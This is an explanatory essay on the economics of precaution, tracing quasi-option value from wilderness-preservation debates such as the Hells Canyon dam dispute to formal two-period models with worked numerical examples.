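# Irreversibility, Learning and Option Value: The Economics of Precaution

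## What does the economics of precaution ask?

The economics of precaution studies how careful a society should be about a possible harm while knowledge of that harm is incomplete and likely to improve. Environmental economists have worked on the question since the mid-1970s. Their usual cases are carbon dioxide, asbestos, chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and foods that may carry disease. In such cases, exposure often builds up over years while research continues. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) noted in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, a central paper in the field, that estimates of climate damage a century ahead then differed by a factor of 20. A government facing such uncertainty still has to set some policy, and it can expect its scientists to know more in ten years.

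The precautionary principle is the best-known legal response to this situation. It appeared in international treaties in the mid-1980s, and economists mostly start from Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", incomplete scientific proof "shall not be used as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against it. Because the wording is "or", irreversibility is only one of two triggers, and serious damage that people could later repair also counts. Some papers misquote the phrase (Gollier and his co-authors print "serious and irreversible"), while the French Barnier law of 1995 does use "and".

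The word "postponing" also matters, because it makes Principle 15 a statement about timing. The governments ruled out one excuse for delay but did not specify how much prevention is right, and "cost-effective" leaves room for ordinary evaluation. Treich (2000), in *Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution*, observes that the principle reverses the usual order, in which knowledge comes before action. He thinks this makes sense only if each decision is a step in a sequence and later evidence can change the next step. He points to the European Parliament's April 2000 vote on genetically modified crops, which reopened the way to confined cultivation under permits that lasted at most ten years and could be revised as research came in.

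Economists ask whether a society that only weighs probabilities, costs and benefits would ever choose to follow the precautionary principle. If it would, the principle needs no special ethical foundation.

### The working vocabulary

Most public cost-benefit analysis rests on expected net present value: the probability-weighted sum of discounted benefits minus costs, computed as if the whole plan had to be fixed today. Discounting means that later money counts for less; at a rate of 10 per cent, 1.10 next year is worth 1 now. Treich gives a small example. A project, say a dam, costs 500 and brings in 200 at once. Later it will bring in either 1,000 or nothing, with equal chances. Its expected net present value is

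−500 + 200 + (½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0) / 1.1 ≈ 154.5.

The figure is positive, so the standard rule is to build. Now let the builder wait until she knows the later return. She gives up the early 200 and builds only on good news, which is worth

½ × (1,000 − 500) / 1.1 ≈ 227.3.

Waiting wins, although neither the dam nor the odds have changed.

This result depends on both news and irreversibility. Without news, waiting would be worth nothing, because the builder would later pay 500 for a return worth 500 on average. An irreversible action removes, or makes very costly, some options that would otherwise be open later. Treich models this as a shrinking set of options, in which building today leaves only the dam tomorrow, while waiting keeps both choices open. If the builder could get her 500 back after bad news, building at once would be best, with a value of about 382 on the same numbers. Economists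 have several names for such gains, including quasi-option value, which is the gain from expected learning given that the irreversible step is not taken now.

An information structure is a description of which signals may arrive before the next decision and how far each would shift beliefs. Treich's illustration is a person who wonders whether to take an umbrella and may hear a weather report before leaving. Some invented figures make it concrete. Suppose she puts the chance of rain at 30 per cent. The forecaster announces rain on 90 per cent of the days when it does rain, and wrongly on 20 per cent of the days that stay dry. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, is

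P(S | M) = P(S) × Q(M | S) / Q(M).

Here P(S) is the prior probability of a state of the world S, such as rain. Q(M | S) is the probability of hearing message M if S is true, and Q(M) is the probability of hearing M at all. She hears "rain" with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, which raises her belief in rain to 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66 per cent. If she hears "dry", it drops to about 5 per cent.

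Before she turns on the radio, her belief is still 30 per cent. The two beliefs she might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each is, average out to exactly that. Expecting news does not make rain more or less likely. It only means that her belief will move, by a lot if the forecaster is good and hardly at all if he is guessing. (Theorists rank information structures formally by how widely they scatter later beliefs.)

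### Learn, then act, or act, then learn

Now suppose the choice is about prevention, such as cutting the use of a chemical that may be toxic. Prevention costs something today, and research may show that it was unnecessary, which is a good reason to wait. In Treich's consumer version, people carry on as normal and stop if the product proves toxic. Economists call this strategy "learn, then act". It is consistent with common sense, and Gollier (2001), in *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?*, argued that the Precautionary Principle contradicts a sound intuition about risk, that you should look before you leap. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, found that participants in the climate policy debate at the turn of the century most often treated future learning as a reason to do less now.

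The case for the opposite strategy, "act, then learn", is that exposure accumulates during the wait, and by the time the knowledge arrives the best response may be gone or very expensive. Treich's historical example is the ozone layer. Scientists had warned by 1974 that chlorine could destroy ozone at high altitude. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to limit the chemicals responsible, in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. Treich grants that in 1974 a catastrophe looked improbable and that the cost of cutting emissions would surely have far exceeded the expected benefit. But he objects that such a calculation leaves out the physical irreversibility, the cost of adjusting later and the growth of knowledge. The example is limited as evidence because it is drawn from the warnings that proved right. It shows the harm delay can do when the threat is real.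 Whether waiting was unwise in 1974 is harder to judge, and Treich himself worries about large sums spent on phantom risks.

Both strategies can appeal to irreversibility, which makes the puzzle hard. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, made this point in 1995, in a passage that Gollier and colleagues quote. A country that cuts emissions fast may scrap power stations early and later find that this was unnecessary, while a country that delays may have to cut faster afterwards and scrap its newer power stations early. The dam example can also support delay if the project is instead a filtering plant, worth 1,000 if the pollutant turns out harmful and nothing if it does not. The numbers are the same, but the calculation now favours holding off on prevention. It favours whichever present choice keeps the other available,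 whether that choice is cautious or risky.

Governments rarely have to choose one policy and stick to it. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes climate policy as "act then learn, then act again", a phrase it credits to Manne and Richels (1992). The practical question is how much to do in the first round.

### Two societies with the same beliefs

To isolate the effect of expected learning, economists compare two societies that face the same risk and costs and have the same preferences and current beliefs about the danger. Society A expects to learn nothing new before its next decision, while Society B expects to have better evidence by then. Gollier and colleagues reason that the precautionary principle has some theoretical support if B should do at least as much prevention today as A, and that the wait-and-see camp is right if B should do less.

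One of their numerical examples shows what "the same beliefs" means. Both societies think it equally likely that a product is very harmful or only mildly so. Members of society A will still think so next period. Members of society B expect one of two equally likely reports, which will move the odds to 70–30 one way or the other. Averaged over the two reports, B's belief is 50–50, like A's. Any difference between their best choices today must therefore come from the prospect of learning.

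Webster compared climate policy with and without learning in two extreme cases, each with one decision now and another ten years later. In the "No Learning" case, the uncertainty is as large at the second decision as at the first. In the "Complete Learning" case, it is gone by the second decision. He showed that expected learning can justify stricter limits today, looser limits, or no change at all. It justifies no change if today's emissions do not alter the marginal cost of the later choice (the cost of emitting one unit more or less), even though what society learns will change that later choice.

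Whether a bigger danger calls for more care is a separate question. A town with a one-in-five chance of flooding may well want higher dikes than a town with a one-in-fifty chance, and explaining why doesn't require a theory of learning. *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) defines prevention as costly activity that makes a loss less likely or less severe, and precaution as a response to limited present information "which may become more complete over time". In Treich's shorter version, prevention is managing a risk and precaution is managing the wait for information. An appeal to the size of the stakes, even a justified one, therefore cannot settle the test, because Society A faces the same stakes and they give it the same reason to be careful.

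When these economists write "scientific uncertainty", they often mean the prospect that knowledge will improve, which confuses readers of the literature. *On the Precautionary Principle* (Godard, 2026), a look back at the French debate, describes Gollier, Jullien and Treich's concept in those words. In this sense, a society that knows very little and expects never to learn more has no scientific uncertainty. The governments at Rio were worried about ignorance as such, so the economists' test captures only part of their concern.

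The test also doesn't measure the value of information. A society might pay a great deal to learn the truth about a pollutant early, even if the prospect of learning it doesn't change the best policy in the meantime. And, as Treich stresses, the theory shows only whether to take more care or less. Working out how much requires numerical models.

### What the answer depends on

Which society should be more careful depends on what is irreversible, how learning happens, people's attitudes to risk, and who decides.

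The damage, the spending on prevention, or both may be irreversible. Webster sorts the older literature by which kind of irreversibility it emphasized. Researchers who focused on lasting environmental harm concluded that the prospect of learning more should lower emissions now, while those who focused on long-lived equipment concluded that it should raise them. Much of the apparent disagreement is about whether the damage or the spending is harder to undo.

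Webster assumes in his model that people learn simply as time passes. He mentions that they may instead update their beliefs as they observe the climate and the economy, or pay for research that gives them better information. When learning comes from time or research, there is more reason to wait, because the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the risky product. With some technologies, however, the evidence comes only from use, so a society that abstains completely would never get it.

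Attitudes to risk matter because a society that expects news also expects to adjust its exposure, which changes the risk it will bear later. Gollier and colleagues found that the direction of the effect depends on how strongly people want to save against future risk compared with how much they dislike risk. *Option Value and Precaution* (Gollier and Treich, 2012) concludes from such results that irreversibility does support keeping more options open when uncertainty is greater, but that this has a weak economic basis as a general prescription because there are other effects too.

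The basic models assume a single planner who represents everyone and carries out her own later plans, but real decisions are made by firms, ministries and rival countries. In *Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or in the face of a global pollution problem, even where a planner would want them. Governments also change their minds. In *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, Martimort and Guillouet model the principle as a cap on risky actions that nobody may adjust for a fixed period, and ask when such a cap is worth having. It would make little sense for the single planner, since it stops her from using what she learns. It is easier to defend where citizens do not trust the people who will make later decisions, and Gollier,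 Jullien and Treich suggest that the principle may serve as a safeguard against opportunism by such people.

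## How did the argument arise from wilderness preservation?

Economists first analyzed the consequences of irreversible choices in debates about land and rivers. In the 1950s, US federal agencies and power companies were competing to dam the country's remaining large rivers. Their economists counted the value of power, flood control and navigation, but not the value of leaving a valley undammed. The theory grew out of attempts to account for that value.

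In *Resource Conservation* (1952), Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at Berkeley, proposed an early precautionary rule for resources that renew themselves unless people run them down too far, such as fish stocks and soils. Past a certain point, recovery becomes impossible or prohibitively expensive. His rule, which he called the safe minimum standard, was that society should keep such resources above that point. For a species, this might mean keeping a breeding population large enough to survive a bad year. Keeping to the standard costs something, as an insurance premium does, but it avoids a loss that could be very large and that nobody can value with confidence.

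The standard is practical because a planner can protect a species without first knowing what it is worth. But it does not limit how much society should pay for that protection. Richard Bishop, who applied the standard to endangered species in 1978, argued that society should follow it unless the cost is unacceptably large, which leaves the political process to decide what cost is unacceptable.

In 1964, Burton Weisbrod considered a private company that owns a park such as Sequoia and can't cover its costs with admission fees. Closing the park and selling the timber might be efficient if everyone who valued the park had paid at the gate. Weisbrod pointed out that some people have never visited but think they might go one day. They would pay something to keep that possibility, but the owner has no way to charge them for it. He called their willingness to pay option demand.

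Option value matters only because closure is hard to undo. If the company could easily reopen the park, nobody would need to pay in advance to keep it running, but felled sequoias take many centuries to replace. Economists later disputed what this option value measures. In Weisbrod's example, people are uncertain about their own future wishes, and he did not model what anyone might learn in the meantime.

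### Krutilla's reconsideration

John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, brought these concerns into mainstream economics with "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), an article in the *American Economic Review*. Banzhaf (2016) recounts in *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* that Krutilla had changed his mind. In a 1958 book on river projects, he and Otto Eckstein had still treated the beauty of wild land as something outside economic efficiency. By 1967 he was arguing that efficiency should include it, because people who feel poorer when a species or a landscape disappears have lost real income, even if they never meant to visit. A dam that destroys the landscape imposes that loss as a cost.

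Krutilla gave two further reasons why the usual accounts leaned towards building. The first was that a society can still dam a canyon it has preserved but cannot restore one it has dammed. The second was that technical progress affects the two uses of the land differently. Harold Barnett, a colleague of Krutilla's, and Chandler Morse had shown in 1963 that food and raw materials had not become more costly over time, because industry kept finding substitutes. Krutilla concluded that the output of a dam or a mine tends to lose value. But nobody can manufacture another wild canyon, so the value of the existing ones rises as more people want to see them.

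Krutilla also saw that decisions that look reasonable individually can together produce a bad result. In a short magazine piece from the same year (Krutilla, 1967), he described a public agency that considers each site separately and always favours the majority, for example by providing a lake for water skiers where a few people used to canoe in white water. Eventually the agency uses up every place that the minority cared about.

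### The dispute over Hells Canyon

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Idaho and Oregon, is the deepest gorge in North America. Its narrowness and the river's strong flow make it an exceptionally good place for a hydroelectric dam. The Idaho Power company finished the last of three dams there in 1967. By then, Banzhaf reports, three parties wanted to build another one downstream, at or near the High Mountain Sheep site: a group of four private utilities, a public power body from Washington State, and the federal Department of the Interior. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such projects, chose the private group. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, challenged the decision in court, partly because he thought his department's plan would better protect migrating fish.

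In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the Supreme Court voted six to two to send the case back and told the commission to consider whether anyone should build there at all. "The test is whether the project will be in the public interest," the majority wrote, and it counted the preservation of wild rivers as part of that interest.

Krutilla testified when the commission took up the case again in 1969. He and his colleagues published their analysis in two articles. *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) sets out the valuation in detail, and *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) builds a general model around it.

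The model has a planner who divides a fixed area L between P units of preserved land and D units of developed land. She chooses how much to invest at each date, I(t), so as to maximise

∫ e^(−ρt) [B_P(P, t) + B_D(D, t) − I(t)] dt.

B_P and B_D are the yearly net benefits of preserved and developed land, and ρ is the discount rate. Investment I turns wild land into developed land D at a constant rate σ, so dD/dt = σI. The constraint I ≥ 0 alone makes development irreversible, because it means the planner can build a dam but never remove one.

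Suppose the ideal amount of development, judged year by year, will rise for a while and then fall. A planner who could remove dams at no cost would match that amount each year, but one who can't should stop building before the peak. She should stop at the level where the discounted gain from a little more development early on would equal the discounted loss from being stuck with it afterwards. She will then have too little development in the earlier years and too much later. She may therefore be right to turn down a dam whose benefits exceed its costs today, because before long she would want it gone. This argument assumes she knows the whole future, so irreversibility gives her a reason to hold back even without uncertainty.

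Fisher and colleagues expected the ideal amount of development in Hells Canyon to fall from the start, as dams lost value and wild land gained it. Delaying construction would then have no advantage, so they concluded that the utilities should build "immediately, if at all". The decision required only a comparison of two present values.

### What the dam was worth

The benefit of a dam is smaller than the value of its electricity, because people would get electricity from another source without it. The dam saves only the difference between its own cost and the cost of the cheapest alternative. Here the alternative was thermal power, generated with heat from coal, oil or nuclear fuel. Krutilla and Cicchetti noted that the cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5 per cent a year over the previous two decades.

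A dam keeps the technology of the year it opens, but thermal plants wear out sooner and their owners replace them with better ones. Conventional analysts ignored this and compared the dam with a thermal plant of current design over the dam's whole life. In Krutilla and Cicchetti's model, a new thermal plant runs 90 per cent of the time, then gradually runs less as more efficient plants take over its output, and retires after 30 years.

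The correction took only 5 to 10 per cent off the gross value of the dam's power, but it halved the net value, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the thermal plants. In an invented example, power costs 90 from the dam and 100 from the thermal plant, so the dam saves 10. If the thermal cost drops to 95, the gross value of the power falls by 5 per cent and the saving falls by 50 per cent.

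With a discount rate of 9 per cent and technical progress of 4 per cent a year, the dam had a present value of $13,809,000.

### What the canyon was worth

The benefits of preserving the canyon came mainly from fishing and hunting. Krutilla and Cicchetti drew the yearly demand for recreation there as a straight line and took the area under it as the benefit. Higher incomes raise what people will pay for a day in the canyon, while population growth and changing tastes bring more visitors. In their preferred case, the price people would pay rose by 5 per cent a year and the number of days by 10 per cent, so the total benefit grew by about 15 per cent a year at first. They assumed that the canyon would be full after 20 years, and that growth in the number of would-be visitors would then slow until it matched population growth by year 50.

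Some of what the canyon offered, such as rare material for scientific research, they could not value at all. They therefore turned the problem round and asked how large the canyon's benefit would have to be in the first year to match the dam. A dollar of first-year benefit that grows in this way is worth $172.35 today at a discount rate of 9 per cent. The threshold is

$13,809,000 / $172.35 ≈ $80,122.

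The next step was to see whether the canyon's value could reach it. State fish and game agencies in Oregon and Idaho had surveyed visitors with the Forest Service's help, and an observer for the companies seeking the licence had followed the work. Krutilla and Cicchetti projected the 1969 visitor counts to 1976 and put a price on each visitor day.

| Use of the canyon | Visitor days | Value per day | First-year benefit |
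|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing and other use of the river | 84,000 | $5 | $420,000 |
| Big-game hunting | 7,000 | $25 | $175,000 |
| Hunting of upland birds | 1,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Poorer hunting for those who remain | 29,000 | $10 | $290,000 |
| Total | | | $895,000 |

The total is about eleven times the threshold. A conventional analyst would have approved the dam, because he would have compared the same $895,000 with $2.9 million, the dam's average yearly benefit calculated without allowing for technical progress or the loss of the canyon.

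Fisher and colleagues set the daily values by judgement, guided by what people paid for private hunting and fishing rights. The margin is so wide that errors in these values hardly matter, but errors in the growth rates do. When they varied their assumptions, they got thresholds between about $40,000 and $147,000, all far below $895,000. But in every case they assumed that the price of a day grew by at least 4 per cent a year and the number of days by at least 7.5 per cent a year at first.

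If the canyon's annual benefit never grew, a dollar a year for ever would be worth only about $11 today at a discount rate of 9 per cent. The threshold would then rise to about $1.24 million, and the dam would be the better choice. Steady growth of about 2.4 per cent a year would be enough to justify preserving the canyon. The case for preservation therefore depends on people valuing wild places more over time, but that value can grow much more slowly than assumed.

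Congress settled the matter at the end of 1975, when it created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the commission from licensing new dams there. It is hard to tell how much the economists' figures contributed.

### Are wild places really unique?

A sceptic may answer that few places are unique. America has other gorges, and an angler who loses one stretch of the Snake can drive to another river. On this view, the loss is only the difference in value between the canyon and the next best place, which may be small. Krutilla and Cicchetti's algebra subtracts the net benefit that displaced visitors would get elsewhere, but they set this term to zero because they assume no similar canyon could take those visitors.

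Fisher and colleagues defend the assumption by distinguishing two kinds of goods. A household does not care whether falling water or burning coal produced its electricity, so one source can easily replace another, but a visitor to a canyon is enjoying the place itself. They add that comparable wild areas were already crowded or rationing entry, so a displaced visitor would find no room or would spoil the trip for others.

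This reply works better for a rare landscape than for bird hunting. Still, the eleven-fold margin means that, at Fisher and colleagues' growth rates, preservation comes out ahead even if visitors would lose only about 9 per cent of the $895,000. But those growth rates also depend on substitutes. Fisher and colleagues expect the price of a day in the wild to rise only if produced goods cannot replace it. If most people would be just as happy at a reservoir with a boat ramp, the canyon's benefit starts lower and grows more slowly.

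They more firmly reject the suggestion that people could simply restore a developed site. A mining company can replant an old coal field, but nobody can replicate a flooded canyon or bring back an extinct species.

### The missing element

The planner in the Hells Canyon study forecasts everything once and learns nothing afterwards. Fisher and colleagues used expected benefits, assumed risk neutrality, and left further treatment of uncertainty for other work. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) later admitted that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had simply replaced uncertain future benefits with their expected value.

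The 1972 article notes that society can revise a decision against the dam if circumstances change, such as an end to the long decline in energy costs. Oil prices rose steeply the next year. But the article's calculation gives no value to being able to respond to such a surprise, so its conclusion that the dam should be built at once or never holds only if the forecast is right.

Krutilla had already made the point informally. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, credit his "Conservation Reconsidered" with recognising that an irreversible project should go ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs by some margin. But in the Hells Canyon work, Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated. They did not need it because the value of recreation alone was enough to justify rejecting the dam. They warned that option value might decide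 the outcome in a closer case, and called for research on how to measure it.

Species offer the clearest example of what a planner might learn. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, concedes that many disputed tracts of land contain no plant or animal that will prove useful to people. But biologists keep discovering species and testing them for medicines and crop breeding, so a government that waits will know more about what a forest contains. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, address the general problem and quote the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated "a stochastic or probabilistic phenomenon as being deterministic".

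Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, developed the argument from a proposed ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. French planners could cut the trees now, or keep the forest and decide later. If they do not yet know how much Parisians will value nearby woods in twenty years, keeping the forest has the same advantage as waiting in Treich's dam example. Planners who replace the uncertain value with its average miss that advantage. Henry showed that doing so leads them to make irreversible choices too often, even if they are not averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher reached a similar result for the development of wild land.

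## What is quasi-option value, and how is it calculated?

Quasi-option value is the gain a planner can expect from learning if she does not take the irreversible step now. Treich's dam is one example. The results of Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974) hold for any payoffs and probabilities, as long as the choice is all or nothing.

### The two-period model

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) examines quasi-option value in notation that makes the argument easy to follow. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the proof in the same notation.

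A planner manages a tract of wild land. In period 1 she develops a share d₁ of it, and in period 2 she may develop a further share d₂. Development is permanent, so d₂ cannot be negative. We assume for now that she can only develop all of the land or none of it, so each share is 0 or 1.

The decision-maker knows the net benefit in period 1, B₁(d₁). The net benefit in period 2, B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), depends on how much land has been developed by then and on θ, a fact she does not yet know, such as whether a plant in the forest will yield a medicine.

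Without learning, she still doesn't know θ when she chooses d₂. With learning, she finds out just before. Fisher and Hanemann assume that the answer comes from research, which goes ahead whether or not anyone develops the tract. (Where only development itself produces the information, the argument changes.)

Write V* for the expected total benefit without learning and V̂ for the same total with learning. E stands for a probability-weighted average and max for the larger of two values. If she develops now, the two totals are equal:

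V*(1) = V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

The news still arrives, but she can no longer act on it. If she preserves the land now, the totals are

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

These differ only in the order of the two operations. Without learning, the planner first averages the payoffs of each choice and then picks the choice with the better average. With learning, she picks the better choice for each value of θ, and the average comes afterwards. The second procedure can never give a lower total, because she is free to ignore the news and do what she would have done without it. (The formal version of this point is known as Jensen's inequality.) Quasi-option value is the difference:

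QOV = V̂(0) − V*(0) ≥ 0.

Learning therefore never lowers the value of preserving now, and it leaves the value of developing now unchanged. The prospect of learning can turn a decision to develop into a decision to preserve, but not the reverse.

### A worked example

Suppose that developing the tract brings a gain of 10 in period 1. In period 2 it brings a gain of 40 with probability 0.6 or a loss of 50 with probability 0.4. All figures are relative to preservation, which therefore counts as zero, and there is no discounting.

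If the planner develops now, she can expect

10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 14.

If she preserves now and learns nothing, she faces the same odds in period 2. Developing then returns 24 − 20 = 4 on average, which is better than zero, so she develops. Preserving now is therefore worth 4, and waiting has only lost her the 10 she could have earned in period 1.

If she preserves now and learns the truth before period 2, she develops only on good news. Preserving now is worth

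0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24.

Preserving now is worth 24 with learning and 4 without it, so quasi-option value is 24 − 4 = 20. Developing now is worth 14 either way, so the prospect of learning changes the better choice from developing to preserving.

The 20 also equals the loss of 50 multiplied by its probability of 0.4. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) interprets this amount in general terms as the expected loss in cases where the planner would undo the development if she could.

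That interpretation applies when development looks worthwhile on average. If the odds were swapped, with a 0.4 chance of gaining 40 and a 0.6 chance of losing 50, a planner without news would never develop. Quasi-option value would then be 0.4 × 40 = 16, and it would come from the chance of learning that development is worthwhile. It would not reverse any decision, because developing now would be worth −4 and she would preserve the land anyway.

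### Why averages lead to too much development

An analyst who replaces the uncertain payoff with its average is computing V* even when V̂ is the right figure. In the example, he treats the period 2 payoff as a certain 4. His estimate for developing now is correct, but he values preserving now at 4 when it is worth 24. Since this mistake can only make preservation look worse than it is, he will sometimes develop when he should wait, but never the reverse. This is the irreversibility effect that Henry identified.

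The planner in the example is risk-neutral, so she would accept a gamble that averages 4 as readily as a certain 4. She prefers to wait because waiting lets her avoid the loss of 50 without giving up the gain of 40. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the benefits could also be measured in utility to allow for a planner who dislikes risk, but the result does not depend on risk aversion.

The analyst can correct his answer without redoing his analysis by subtracting quasi-option value from the value of developing now. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a shadow tax on development, meaning a charge that exists only in the calculation. Subtracting 20 lowers the value of developing now from 14 to −6, compared with 4 for preserving. The analyst now correctly chooses to preserve, and the margin of 10 is also correct.

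### Changing the numbers

Developing now can be better than waiting if the news is likely to be unreliable, the early benefit is large or the development costs little to undo.

**Weaker information.** Suppose a study will report before period 2, and that it is right 90 per cent of the time whichever outcome is true. The planner develops only if the report is favourable. The chance of a favourable report that is right is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the chance of one that is wrong is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Preserving now is worth

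0.54 × 40 − 0.04 × 50 = 19.6.

Quasi-option value drops to 15.6, and she should still wait. If the study is right with probability q and she would act on its report, preserving now is worth 44q − 20. This equals 14, the value of developing now, when q is about 77 per cent, so she should develop at once if the study is less reliable than that. If q is below about 55 per cent, quasi-option value is zero, because development would still have a positive average return after an unfavourable report and she would go ahead whatever the report.

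News may also be worth less because it might not arrive in time. If a perfectly reliable study has probability r of finishing before period 2, quasi-option value is 20r, and waiting is no longer the better choice when r falls below one half.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) defines one information source as better than another if the second is equivalent to the first with noise added. A better source is at least as valuable to every decision-maker, whatever their attitude to risk. Its examples of better sources include a survey with a larger sample, and a clinical trial of a plant-based drug instead of a test on laboratory rats.

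If the benefit in period 1 is a larger amount, b, developing now is worth b + 4. A planner who expects no news values waiting at 4, so develops now whenever b is positive. A planner who expects perfect news values waiting at 24, so develops now only if b is more than 20. The prospect of learning therefore changes the decision when b is between 0 and 20. At b = 25, both planners develop now, although quasi-option value is still 20.

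The net present value of developing now can exceed the quasi-option value even when waiting is the better choice. Suppose b is 18, so that the expected net present value of developing now, compared with never developing, is 22. This exceeds the quasi-option value of 20, but waiting is worth 24. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains the difference between 20 and 24. A planner who preserves now can still develop later, and that option is worth 4 even if she learns nothing. Traeger calls this the simple option value. His rule is that she should develop now only if the net present value is larger than these two option values added together, which here means more than 20 + 4 = 24.

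**A way to reverse development.** Now suppose that the planner can restore the land in period 2 at a cost of c, and that restoration avoids the whole loss of 50. If she develops now and then hears bad news, she pays c, provided it is less than 50. Developing now is worth

10 + 0.6 × 40 − 0.4c = 34 − 0.4c.

This exceeds the 24 from waiting if c is less than 25, so developing at once can be justified even if restoration isn't free. But if restoration costs between 25 and 50, she should still wait, even though she would pay for it if she had already developed and the news was bad.

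Quasi-option value is still 20 in this version, because it measures the gain from learning when the land is preserved. But it is no longer the right correction, because someone who has developed the land can now also respond to what she learns by restoring it. Her gain from learning is 20 − 0.4c. Learning therefore favours preservation by only 0.4c, the difference between the two gains, so the correction shrinks as restoration gets cheaper.

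### Three conditions that must hold together

The argument in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of the OECD's manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn before the next choice. Removing any one of these from the example makes developing now the better option.

| Case | Develop now | Preserve now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
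| All three conditions hold | 14 | 24 | Preserve |
| No uncertainty: development is sure to bring 4 in period 2 | 14 | 4 | Develop |
| No irreversibility: restoration is free | 34 | 24 | Develop |
| No learning before period 2 | 14 | 4 | Develop |

If the planner knew for certain that development would lose 50, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would lead her to preserve the land, and waiting for news would have no value.

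The last row also applies when research arrives too late. Even a perfect study has no value to this planner if it is published after the second decision. The row also covers ignorance that no research can remove, and the OECD concludes that delay has no benefit in that case.

The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. If the bad outcome is a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 50, the payoff is still uncertain, development is still permanent and the truth still comes out before period 2. But the planner will develop whatever she learns, so quasi-option value is zero and she only loses the early benefit by waiting. Graham-Tomasi likewise writes in his 1985 paper that the prospect of learning has no effect if the planner cannot find out that her choice was wrong.

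### When developing now is still right

In 1984, A. M. Freeman appeared to dispute that quasi-option value is always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in their 1985 note that he had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which is V̂(0) − V̂(1). In the original example, quasi-option value is 20 and the net benefit of preservation is 10. If the period-1 benefit rises from 10 to 30, quasi-option value is still 20, but the net benefit of preservation becomes 24 − 34 = −10, so the planner should develop.

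Arrow and Fisher wrote, in a passage that the 1985 note quotes, that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". They never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

Impatience can also outweigh the value of news. Traeger considers an investment that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Its net present value is 1. If the investor waits a period and learns which return to expect, she invests only on good news and makes a profit of 3 half the time. Waiting is worth 1.5β today, where the discount factor β is the present value of 1 received next period. This is the sum of β, the value of investing later without any news, and a quasi-option value of 0.5β. When β is below two thirds, she should invest at once even though quasi-option value is positive.

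### Putting a figure on it

Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper includes a partly hypothetical calculation for a wild relative of maize, found during a deliberate search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial and immune to several major viruses. Growers and consumers would gain if breeders could use it to develop a cheaper kind of maize, but this depended on the habitat surviving long enough for someone to find the plant.

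They used simplified supply and demand equations for American maize. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the tract would bring any such benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would bring a benefit, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion from preservation and $3.111 billion from development.

On those averages, an analyst who ignored learning would develop if doing so brought any gain in the first period. With learning included, that gain would have to exceed the quasi-option value of $0.328 billion. Quasi-option value is positive because preservation might still turn out to be the better use, even though development looks about four times as valuable on average. The probabilities are invented, so the figure is an illustration of the method, not an estimate of the tract's value.

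Fisher and Hanemann agree with Freeman that quasi-option value results from a properly structured analysis. A planner who has allowed for learning at each later decision has already included it, so she would count it twice by adding it as a separate benefit of the forest. She has to work through the possible messages and her best response to each, as in the examples above.

Few researchers have calculated quasi-option value with real data. The OECD describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that it mattered much less than conventional valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits the rest of the world and how fast its value rises as forests become scarcer. Krutilla and Cicchetti's result for Hells Canyon depended on a similar growth rate. On this limited evidence, a planner who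 includes quasi-option value but gets the basic values wrong may make a worse decision than one who leaves it out but gets them right.

### When development can be partial

Real planners can often develop part of a tract, but in the original example this makes no difference. Developing each hundredth of the land brings 0.1 in period 1 and adds an expected loss of 0.2 from bad news in period 2, so if it is right to preserve one hundredth, it is right to preserve them all. Whenever benefits rise linearly with the area developed, the best choice is to develop all of the land or none of it.

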